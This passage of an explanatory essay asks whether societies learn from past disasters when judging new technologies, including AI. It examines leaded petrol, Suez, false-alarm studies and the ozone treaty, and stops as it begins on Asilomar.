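# Do People Learn from Past Disasters When They Judge New Technological Risks?

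## The argument from history and what would count as learning

People judging a new technology have little direct evidence about it, so they often reason from what earlier generations did with earlier inventions. Some point to disasters that followed ignored warnings and expect more of the same. Others point to alarms that came to nothing, or to dangerous inventions that governments managed to restrain. Both arguments raise the question of collective learning, which is whether a group, organisation or society lastingly changes what it does because of what happened before. Remembering the event isn't enough, since a town can hold a yearly service for flood victims and go on building in the flood plain.

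In September 2026, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) drew opposite lessons from the history of the atomic bomb. They were responding to a series of warnings from inside the AI companies, including a 12 September essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* revisited the magazine's coverage from 1945. Days after Hiroshima, its editor, Freda Kirchwey, argued that humanity would survive only if an international body with real power took charge of the bomb. By October the magazine was calling world government unfeasible, and within months the Cold War had ended hopes of cooperation. The article offers little more hope for AI.

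The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, draws the opposite lesson from the same eighty years. He recalls that in 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that a nuclear world war was coming and that nobody could prevent it. The war never came, and the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired. Mueller agrees with a New York Times editorial that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." Maness (2026) draws much the same lesson in the title of a column, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*.

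Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* draws a lesson about method instead. In 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, asked whether an explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would dissipate energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article argues that frightening claims about AI should be examined with the same rigour. All of these writers assume that the bomb is a fair comparison for AI, but *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) makes clear that this is disputed.

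### Two arguments from one record

Pessimists rarely set their argument out in full. In premises it comes to this:

1. People have repeatedly chosen courses that caused great harm, often after an early warning, meaning credible evidence of the hazard that was available before most of the harm occurred.
2. Later generations did not reliably change their conduct.
3. The same kinds of people and institutions will judge a new technology.
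4. So confidence that they will judge it well is unwarranted.

The optimist's argument has the same shape:

1. People have repeatedly raised alarms about new technologies that proved false or greatly exaggerated.
2. Where the danger was real, later generations often restrained the technology or made it safer.
3. The same kinds of people and institutions will judge a new technology.
4. So it is reasonable to expect that they will judge it tolerably well.

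The first two premises on each side are factual, and historians can check them. In *The Lessons of Disasters*, Fressoz (2011) gives the pessimist some support. He argues that the people who carried out the industrial revolution knew how uncertain its consequences were and chose to go ahead anyway. In 1855, for instance, the French lawyer Eugène Huzar warned in a book that fumes from factories and steamboats might disturb the world's climate within a century or two. Fressoz also argues that disasters change little. Soon after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, China and India confirmed plans for fifty reactors while saying they were learning from the accident.

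That last example is weaker than it seems. Continuing to use reactors after an accident shows a failure to learn only if the reactors were a mistake, and a government could have studied Fukushima closely and still decided to build. Fressoz also gives an example that fits the optimist's view better. In 1822 the French interior minister banned steam engines near inhabited places before they had caused any trouble.

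The two lists of facts don't conflict, because people can have ignored many warnings and also raised many false alarms. Words like "repeatedly" and "often" can be true of both, so only a count, or at least a rough estimate of how common each was, could favour one side.

The premise about the same people and institutions differs because it is an inference from past to future, which archival work cannot establish. Both sides need it. Two of the September writers, Mueller and Kluth, agree that the Cold War became stable but disagree about whether the same will happen with AI. Mueller treats that stability as a reason for calm. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, explains it with game theory, in which rational rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can settle into deterrence. But he thinks nothing about AI is stable, since the systems have leapt ahead within a few months.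 The Nation doubts the premise for a different reason. In the nuclear crises a person had to give the order, and on a few occasions someone refused. The magazine fears that with AI people are preparing to give up even that control.

The optimist also claims more than the pessimist, who says only that confidence lacks support and could be right even if everything goes well. To predict good outcomes, the optimist has to show both that they were common and that whatever produced them is still in place.

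### The saying that nobody learns from history

The playwright George Bernard Shaw gave the pessimist's second premise a famous short form shortly after the First World War. In *Heartbreak House and Horseback Hall*, the preface to one of his plays, he agreed with the German philosopher Hegel that "we learn from history that men never learn anything from history." Hegel had put it a little differently. In *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, the English version of lectures he gave in Berlin from 1822, he claimed that "peoples and governments never have learned anything from history". He was talking about states, and he allowed that examples of virtue from the past are useful in the moral teaching of children.

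His reason matters more than the slogan, and people who repeat the slogan usually drop it. Hegel did not blame stupidity or short memories. He thought that each period's circumstances are so peculiar to it that a general principle gives no help under the pressure of great events, and he found nothing shallower than the way French revolutionaries kept appealing to Greece and Rome. If he was right, the trouble lies in the fit between old cases and new ones. That is awkward for the optimist, but it's hardly better for the pessimist, who also wants to reason from old cases to a new one. (Hegel's remark is, after all, a general lesson drawn from history.)

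The other familiar saying is George Santayana's "Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it", from a book of 1905. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Santayana (1863—1952)* gives this exact wording and notes that people often misquote it. Santayana, a Spanish-born philosopher who taught at Harvard, was claiming that if people forget the past, they will repeat it. It does not follow that remembering the past prevents repetition, though people often cite the sentence as if it did.

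Buchanan's 1979 chapter *The Lessons of History* points out that Hitler knew what the Russian climate had done to Napoleon's army and invaded anyway. Buchanan grants that there is some truth in the cynical saying that people don't learn from history. But he argues that anyone who blames disasters on a failure to learn must also count the many founders of constitutions and empires who read their times correctly. That is fair, although founders may also succeed through luck or force, so their success doesn't necessarily show that they learned from the past.

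### Four tests, and the case of Suez

"Learning" covers several achievements, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next. Four tests keep them apart:

- People remember the lesson.
- The lesson changes their conduct.
- The lesson carries over to a new kind of case.
- The lesson is the right one.

In Russia, Hitler remembered the past, but it did not change what he did. A city that raises its sea wall after a flood has changed its conduct, and if the change lasts, it counts as collective learning in the full sense. The city may still judge the risks of the chemical works upriver no better than before. For a new technology, the most important tests are whether a lesson carries over from other risks and whether it is right, because nobody has yet had a disaster with the technology itself.

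The Suez crisis of 1956 shows how a lesson can meet every test except the last. On 26 July Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's leader, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. British politicians remembered the 1930s well. According to History News Network, Harold Macmillan, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, called Nasser "an Asiatic Mussolini" in his diary the next day. On 2 August Hugh Gaitskell, leader of the opposition, told the House of Commons that Britain had faced exactly the same thing from Mussolini and Hitler. According to The Conversation, Anthony Eden, the prime minister, saw the nationalisation as the equivalent of Hitler's march into the Rhineland in 1936, which Britain and France had let happen.

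So Eden used force, as the leaders of the 1930s had failed to do. Britain and France, acting with Israel, attacked Egypt that autumn, and American pressure forced them to stop. *Suez and Saddam*, an essay opposing the coming war in Iraq, describes the result as a fiasco that ended Eden's career. The historian Hennessy (1996) sums up the lesson of his premiership as how not to do it.

Nationalising a canal company was very different from German rearmament, and some people saw this at the time. The Manchester Guardian called the parallel misleading, though a columnist in The Spectator that September replied that the Rhineland and Suez were "remarkably similar". A defender of Eden could also argue that only the execution was wrong, since Hennessy quotes a contemporary's judgement that the decision misfired for lack of American cooperation. But the vivid memory of the 1930s had displaced a more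 relevant one. Engelsberg Ideas' *The pitfalls of hindsight* notes that neither Eden nor Macmillan, nor apparently anyone in the Foreign Office, considered a much closer precedent, the Abadan crisis of 1951, in which Iran had nationalised British oil holdings.

In August, Gaitskell drew the same comparison as Eden, but he later became a fierce critic of Eden's policy. Agreeing on which past case a new one resembles evidently does not settle what to do about it. People also kept arguing from past cases after the failure at Suez. *Suez and Saddam* rejects Tony Blair's use of the 1930s as a guide to Iraq, then offers Suez as the better guide.

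### Who does the learning

Individuals learn by remembering, and their knowledge goes with them when they retire or die. Organisations learn by changing their procedures, training and equipment. For a society to learn, the lesson has to reach its laws, schools and customs, which can keep working after everyone has forgotten the event behind them. For example, a builder can follow a fire code without having heard of the fire that led to it.

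Individuals can learn from history without the institutions around them doing so. Shaw's example was Woodrow Wilson, a historian before he became the American president. Wilson had written about how the victors of the American Civil War abused their victory for fifteen years. In Shaw's account, he then watched the victors of 1918 settle down to do the same, knowing that protest was hopeless. Shaw was writing polemic and guessing at Wilson's state of mind, but it is fairly common for one person to know the precedent while the governments around him respond to other pressures. Conversely, an organisation can keep a sound rule through several generations of staff who could not explain it.

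The pessimist claims that later generations did not change their conduct. Companies and governments make most of the decisions about a new technology, so this claim needs evidence about how they acted. Findings about individual memory or judgement are only indirect evidence.

### Two ways of being wrong

Judging a hazard can go wrong in two directions, and the arguments from history tend to look at one each.

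| | The hazard is real | The hazard does not exist, or is much smaller than feared |
|---|---|---|
| **People act on it** | Heeded warning | False positive |
| **People do not act on it** | False negative | Correct reassurance |

A false negative is a real hazard that people treated as safe or did nothing about. A false positive is a feared hazard that people acted on and later found to be nonexistent or much smaller than they had thought. The fear of igniting the atmosphere ended in correct reassurance. The case is unusually clear because the physicists could settle the question by calculation before anyone took the risk.

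Most cases are less clear, and the two outcomes in the top row are the hardest to tell apart. In both, people raise an alarm, somebody acts, and no disaster follows. Mueller's essay runs into this difficulty because he counts the predictions of nuclear war as false alarms but also credits society with an ability to restrain dangerous inventions. If restraint prevented the war, the hazard was real and at least some of the alarm was useful, even though Morgenthau was wrong to say that nothing could be done. The absence of nuclear war does not by itself show whether restraint prevented it or the alarm was false.

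Lessons drawn from one kind of error can lead to the other. The Rhineland was a false negative, and the resolve never to repeat it helped to produce Suez, which is usually seen as a false positive. Judging whether people learned from a disaster therefore requires counting both false negatives and false positives. A government that acts on every alarm will miss very few real hazards, but that doesn't show good judgement.

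We need two more terms to weigh the errors against each other. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares with a new case to estimate its outcome. A base rate is how often a given outcome occurred in that class. If a historian collected a hundred alarms about new technologies and found that twenty had been justified, the base rate of justified alarms would be 20 percent. Another historian who counted only the alarms raised by a technology's own makers might get quite a different figure, and choosing between the two classes is a separate problem.

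## Ignored warnings and false alarms about past technologies

Leaded petrol is one of the best-documented cases of an early warning that people heard but did not act on. From 1923, American companies sold petrol mixed with tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound that stopped engines from "knocking", the noise of fuel igniting too soon. Their exhaust spread lead through the streets for half a century. The US government held a public conference on leaded petrol in 1925 and published the minutes, so we can see fairly precisely who knew what and who made the decisions.

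### What people knew about lead

People knew that lead was poisonous long before the 1920s. The quotation in the title of Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* comes from Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army who noted the effect in the first century. A 1723 law, one of America's earliest on public health, banned lead coils in rum stills because drinkers fell ill. In 1768 the English physician George Baker traced yearly outbreaks of colic in Devon to lead in the cider presses. Cider was the county's main export, and clergymen, mill owners and other doctors condemned him for his finding.

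Doctors also knew that lead paint could poison children. In 1892 an Australian doctor linked the poisoning of ten children to the paint on their verandas, and in 1914 American doctors reported the death of a child who had chewed the paint off his crib. Much of Europe and Australia banned lead paint between 1909 and the 1930s, though to protect painters rather than children. The United States allowed it on indoor surfaces until 1971.

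Nobody had yet measured how much lead people would take in from exhaust fumes, and nobody knew whether amounts too small to cause visible symptoms did any harm.

### The companies hear the warning

General Motors wanted a more powerful engine to compete with Ford, and its chemist Thomas Midgley, who later invented chlorofluorocarbons, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock. Charles Kettering, president of the company that sold the additive, told a 1925 conference that alcohols also allowed high compression without knocking. Needleman and Gee think the companies chose lead over alcohol because alcohol would have earned them much less.

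In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that leaded gasoline was a "serious menace to the public health", since lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General, passed the warning to the chairman of General Motors and asked whether anyone had considered the effects on health. Midgley wrote back for General Motors before the product went on sale. He said the company had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", but he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

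General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to run animal experiments. According to Needleman and Gee, the Bureau agreed to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in its internal letters, and to submit its drafts to the company for "comments, criticism and approval". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to join the study because General Motors was paying for it. Soon afterwards he lost his long-standing contract with the Bureau and another with Standard Oil.

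In late October 1924, a worker at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead laboratory in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate, and he died within days. Four more men from the plant died that week, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six workers had died at two other sites, one run by DuPont and one by General Motors. Men at the DuPont plant called it "the house of butterflies" because they hallucinated insects. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines published its report on leaded gasoline, which found no risk to the public. Several experts, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals and exposed them too briefly.

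These deaths were a warning about the factories, but they did not show how leaded petrol would affect people in the street, because the workers had handled the concentrated liquid. The companies relied on this difference. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol after the deaths, but the ban was short-lived. In a February letter, Henderson (1925) complained that the New York Public Health Council had just "virtually" authorised its sale to the public, and he pressed for a commission of inquiry.

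### The conference of May 1925

Cumming called the conference for 20 May. According to the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), he began by telling the delegates that no federal law allowed his service to control the sale of a substance like tetraethyl lead, even if the delegates found it harmful. The service had also lacked the money to investigate, so the work had gone to the Bureau of Mines.

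Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial medicine, reminded the meeting that lead accumulates slowly in the body and seldom produces striking symptoms. She knew of no lead trade that was entirely safe, even under medical supervision, and asked how anyone would supervise a whole country. As a precedent, she cited a solvent used on fighter planes that had made British workers ill in 1916. Chemists had found a substitute by the next year, during the war and after only twelve deaths. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, wanted sales to stop until a publicly funded study had proved the product safe, and the American Federation of Labor agreed.

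Supporters of leaded fuel also had evidence. Health officials in Cincinnati had visited every filling station in the city and found no employee who knew of anyone made ill by the fuel. A naval officer had flown for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing in his face and felt no ill effects. These observations were reasonable evidence against sudden, obvious poisoning, but they could not rule out slow harm. Henderson answered that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. He said doctors in the hat-making town of Danbury had missed mercury poisoning in men whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

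Frank Howard, speaking for the manufacturers, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would save so much petroleum. He told the delegates that only proof of harm, not fear alone, could justify the company in abandoning it. Burnham replied that it had been no gift of God to the eleven men it killed. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) took the title of their history of the controversy, *A 'gift of God'?*, from Howard's phrase.

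The argument was ultimately about whether to suspend sales of the petrol. New York's health commissioner moved that a committee of experts report by January and that sales stop until then. Francis Patterson of Pennsylvania's labour department wanted to delete the part about sales, asking where the clinical evidence would come from if nobody sold the petrol. Henderson answered that a large experiment could still supply a considerable number of garages while the product stayed off general sale. Cumming pointed out that the vote would be advisory in any case.

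The manufacturers had meanwhile suspended sales themselves. They resumed sales when Cumming's committee reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that 90 percent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

### Who had to prove what

Henderson had said earlier that nobody should introduce such a poison without "absolute proof" that it posed no danger to the public, while Howard wanted proof of danger before anyone withdrew it. Taken literally, Henderson's standard would block almost any new product, since nobody can prove that something has no risk. Howard's standard could have worked if somebody independent had been looking for the harm, but hardly anyone was.

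*Round and Round It Goes*, a history of childhood lead poisoning, describes American lead research from the 1920s to the mid-1960s as dominated by the industry, and particularly by Robert Kehoe. Kehoe presented data at the 1925 conference, and from that year until 1958 he was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive. He also ran a laboratory funded by the lead and car industries. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls him the industry's designated spokesman. The people who would lose most from a finding of harm controlled most of the research, and under Howard's rule the product stayed on sale as long as they found none. This does not show that Kehoe falsified anything.

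The industry also maintained that the lead in people's bodies was normal. This was hard to refute because nearly everyone had been exposed by then, leaving researchers no unexposed population for comparison. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists, notably Clair Patterson, looked for a baseline in the past and concluded that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

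Until about the same time, doctors thought childhood lead poisoning was an acute illness that attacked the brain. Later research found harm in children who had no symptoms. Needleman and Gee list lower intelligence, shorter attention and disruptive behaviour among the effects, most of them permanent. Researchers have found damage at 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood and below, with no apparent safe threshold. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. This number is a journalist's extrapolation from official figures, so it is only a rough guide.

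The United States finally acted against leaded petrol partly for health reasons and partly to protect catalytic converters. Carmakers were fitting these to clean up exhaust gases, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium account, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that someone would invent a converter without platinum, so it also ordered reductions on health grounds. Industry fought the order in the courts and lost. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that blood tests of national samples, taken each year from 1976, then showed lead levels falling closely in line with the use of lead in petrol. Japan had regulated first. Europe phased out leaded petrol mostly between 1998 and 2005, and the last country to sell it for ordinary cars stopped in 2021.

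Leaded petrol was a false negative by any reasonable standard. In 1925 Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. The people who gave the warnings did not have the later evidence about children, though, and a fair-minded official in 1925 could have been unsure how large the hazard was, but leaving the question to the manufacturer for forty years is much harder to defend.

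### The "Late lessons" volumes

Needleman and Gee wrote their account for the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The two volumes are probably the best-known collection of such histories. The first, published in 2001, drew twelve lessons from fourteen cases. One lesson was to keep regulators independent of interested parties. Another was to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern.

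The editors did not try to sample cases at random. For the second volume, they chose topics with an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. They invited authors who knew the cases well, many through long personal involvement. David Gee, who began the project, co-wrote the chapter on lead, and Needleman was a leading researcher on lead in children. Each author answered the same seven questions, and outside experts reviewed the chapters. These are good methods for getting each history right, but they don't show whether the cases are typical.

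The agency found much the same causes of delay across its cases:

- The problems were new and hard to understand.
- Officials evaluated the available information poorly or inconsistently.
- The corporate and scientific establishments of the day resisted.
- Institutions preferred the status quo and the short term.

The delay in acting on warnings was even longer for asbestos than for lead. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in common use until 1999. As with lead, manufacturers were careful about wording. Needleman and Gee report that, at the manufacturers' request, early studies of asbestos workers at first avoided the word "cancer" and used less familiar terms such as "malignancy".

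At Minamata in Japan, the chemical company Chisso poisoned people by releasing mercury into the bay where they fished. The company's own doctor, Hosokawa, worked out early on that its waste was the cause, but he was told to keep quiet. Japanese society didn't ignore his warning, because the company kept it from the public. Officials who hear a warning and dismiss it have judged badly, but better judgement can't help if the warning never reaches them. In that case, the remedy is more likely to be disclosure rules or protection for employees who speak out.

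Companies have also obscured warnings by funding disagreement about them. Kovarik describes how the industry financed scientists willing to support it as leaded petrol grew more profitable. This is manufactured doubt, a deliberate effort to make evidence of a hazard look weaker or more disputed than it is. It can mislead even careful officials, because it looks the same from outside as real scientific disagreement. But companies may run such campaigns whether or not their product is dangerous. Proof that a company paid for doubt is a good reason to distrust its studies, but someone still has to find out whether the product does harm.

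### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2001 volume contained no false positives, meaning cases where precaution proved unnecessary. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples but judged none of them suitable. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act on a credible hazard before the science is settled, believed there were many such cases. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined that claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and two of them updated the work for the agency's second volume.

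For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. Most came from a handful of books by sceptics of regulation. They accept a case as genuine only if regulators took measures against a suspected risk, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They borrow the phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means a probability of 67 to 95 percent.

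Only four cases passed. The other 84 went into five categories, with these totals in the published list:

- **Real risks (28 cases).** Evidence showed a hazard and exposure to it. Acid rain is here, because it had damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests.
- **"The jury is still out" (32).** The science did not reach high confidence either way, as with mobile phones and brain tumours.
- **Unregulated alarms (11).** People raised a concern but no regulator acted on it. The supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism is an example.
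- **Too narrow a definition of risk (7).** A critic had refuted one danger and overlooked another. A hair dye might not cause one cancer but still be linked to a different one.
- **Risk-risk trade-offs (6).** Removing one hazard would create another. Nitrites in bacon can form carcinogens, but they also prevent botulism.

The best-documented of the four genuine false positives is the American swine flu programme of 1976. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Officials were determined not to repeat the delays of 1957, when the flu arrived before most of the vaccine had reached anyone, and 1968, when they recognised the new strain too late. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but his committee never properly discussed the idea. President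 Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country.

Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of reports linking it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had heard of 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came. As at Suez, people had applied the lesson of an earlier failure to a case it turned out not to fit. But Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong given what officials knew, and they have a point, because a government that vaccinates against every plausible pandemic will sometimes prepare for one that doesn't arrive.

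The other three false alarms did less damage. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the rats' cancer does not apply to humans. The Food and Drug Administration long withheld approval for irradiating food to kill germs, although reviews eventually found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize (corn) because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to ruin much of the harvest again. The disease returned, but in a much milder form. Of the four false alarms, only those over saccharin and food irradiation were about a technology, since the others concerned a virus and a plant disease.

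### Cox's objection and a recount

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worrying about false positives is not a good reason to oppose precaution. In the same journal, Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of checking for false positives but rejected their method. In his view, they had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He wrote that in some cases they had mistaken regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions for true values, or ambiguous statistical associations for known causes. For example, they had assumed that children were swallowing contaminated soil and treated this as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. They had also counted a company's contamination of its own product as evidence of a real risk. Cox argued that such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why Hansen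 and colleagues found so few false positives.

The authors replied in the same issue, and Hansen and Tickner returned to the problem in 2013. They grant that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different number. They published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise, and they say the large number of cases makes them confident of the main finding. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of carelessness. It is a weaker answer to Cox, because adding cases does not correct a criterion that is consistently biased in one direction. Their list of real risks includes damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, which few scientists would dispute, but it also includes monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring.

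Even if every case stays in the category they gave it, the total depends heavily on which categories count as false alarms.

| What counts as a false alarm | Cases | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the four accepted cases | 4 | 5% |
| Those four and the unregulated alarms | 15 | 17% |
| Those four and the undecided cases | 36 | 41% |
| Those four, the unregulated alarms and the undecided cases | 47 | 53% |
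| Everything except the real risks | 60 | 68% |

A case that scientists cannot settle is neither a false alarm nor a justified one. The last three rows therefore favor the critics too much, and the 5 percent in the top row is low partly because the total includes 32 undecided cases. Another 32 cases were settled, 28 as real risks and four as false positives, so the false-positive share among them is about 13 percent.

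The unregulated alarms don't belong in a count of how often regulators overreact, but they do belong in a count of how often people raise the alarm over nothing. The MMR scare is a clear example of a false alarm, and it did harm even though no regulator acted on it, because British parents stopped vaccinating their children. Not all eleven alarms were groundless, since one concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

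These percentages are not base rates for warnings in general, because the 88 cases are all accusations of overreaction, mostly made by people who opposed regulation. The study tests those accusations and gives good reason to distrust the critics' lists, since at least some of their favourite examples were real hazards. Hansen and Tickner also say that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but their data cannot show this because they did not count false negatives in a comparable way. Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute about their own field. Boffetta and colleagues argued in 2008 that it is especially prone to false positives, and *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* argues in response that the same processes can produce false negatives.

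### Why a collection of disasters cannot settle it

The "Late lessons" volumes describe many cases in which people ignored good evidence for decades, but they cannot show what share of warnings deserved to be heeded, because the cases were selected by their outcome. Suppose experts in each of two countries gave a thousand warnings about new products over a century, and 900 were right in one country but only 50 in the other. An editor in either country could probably fill a book with two dozen cases of sound warnings that people had ignored, and the two books would look much the same.

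The same problem affects explanations for delay. The agency found business opposition in case after case, but companies presumably resist false warnings as well as true ones. A historian would have to compare how often companies opposed each kind to learn whether opposition is evidence about the hazard. Opposition also can't explain why some warnings failed unless it was rarer or weaker where warnings succeeded.

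False alarms are also less well documented than disasters. A disaster leaves victims, lawsuits and company archives, while people tend to forget a false alarm once it has passed. Hansen and Tickner found so little written about the corn blight that they could not answer all their questions about it.

A researcher could build a better sample by collecting every warning about a new technology that appeared in certain journals or reached a certain agency in a given decade, before looking at the outcomes. The researcher would define in advance what counts as a real hazard and what counts as action, and someone who did not know the later history could judge how good the evidence was at the time. Each warning would then go into one of the four boxes, whether or not anyone remembers it. This sample would still miss hazards that nobody warned about, so the researcher would also need a separate list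 of known harms from technology to see how many were preceded by a warning.

The follow-up would also have to be long. A researcher who checked in 1950 on the warnings of the 1920s would quite likely have classed leaded petrol as a false alarm. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), one of the books from which Hansen and Tickner took their cases, covers fears about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which left more than thirty years for evidence to accumulate.

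## Technologies that were restricted, and the nuclear record

Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which governments handled far better. The treaty that phased out CFCs is probably the best evidence for optimists, who also cite the early rules on genetic engineering, a few technologies that societies have declined to use, and the eight decades since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war. Like the "Late lessons" cases, these became famous because of their outcomes, so we can't use them to estimate how often people heed warnings. They do show that people sometimes heed them, and in some cases why.

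### The ozone layer

CFCs don't burn and are hardly poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and cleaning solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, since each round of reactions leaves it free to react again. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

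A few countries, including the United States, restricted CFCs in spray cans by about 1980, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, objected that the case was only a theory. In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by about a third. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements that same month. The protocol required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and amendments from 1990 onward turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

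Governments acted on an early warning, though the harm had already begun. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, a study based on computer simulations, found that ozone in the upper stratosphere was already declining between 1950 and 1964. The simulated trend was about eleven times larger than natural variation, so the right instruments might have detected the problem a decade before Molina and Rowland thought of it.

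Several things made CFCs easier to restrict than lead. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all of them, so governments knew whom to regulate. Those companies could also expect to sell the substitutes, whereas the makers of leaded petrol had no such incentive to switch to alcohol. The CFC makers' incentive was partly a result of regulation, since DuPont had let its research on substitutes lapse and resumed it when international limits looked likely. Scientists could also measure the damage directly and compare it with records from before the ozone hole appeared, but they had no similarly recent records from before lead pollution.

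The treaty has worked. Countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the substances it bans, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. Their 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page by the American weather and oceans agency, NOAA.

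One year's ozone hole is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades, and WMO (2026) puts its maximum ozone deficit more than 25 percent below the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual winds around Antarctica and reports that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as many ozone-destroying chemicals as in 2000.

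Even here, the negotiators misjudged feedstocks, the ozone-destroying chemicals that factories convert into other products. They exempted feedstocks because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would leak and that production would decline. Production rose instead, with use growing by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now leaks. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, calculate that leaks at this rate could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years, with a range of six to eleven. Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* notes that some of the growth comes from making the gases that replaced CFCs.

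Scientists found this error because they kept measuring, and the treaty's members still meet to revise the treaty. In July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), they discussed how much money poorer countries will need to comply in 2027 to 2029. This is collective learning in the full sense, because the change in conduct has lasted almost forty years. But it depends on the measurements, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO has warned that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

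The lesson has carried over less well to other problems. The diplomats who wrote the 1992 climate convention copied the ozone treaties by starting with a general agreement and leaving binding limits for later, but carbon dioxide emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels had far more producers than CFCs, and in 1992 they had no cheap substitute.

### Asilomar and the rules on genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg postponed the experiment.

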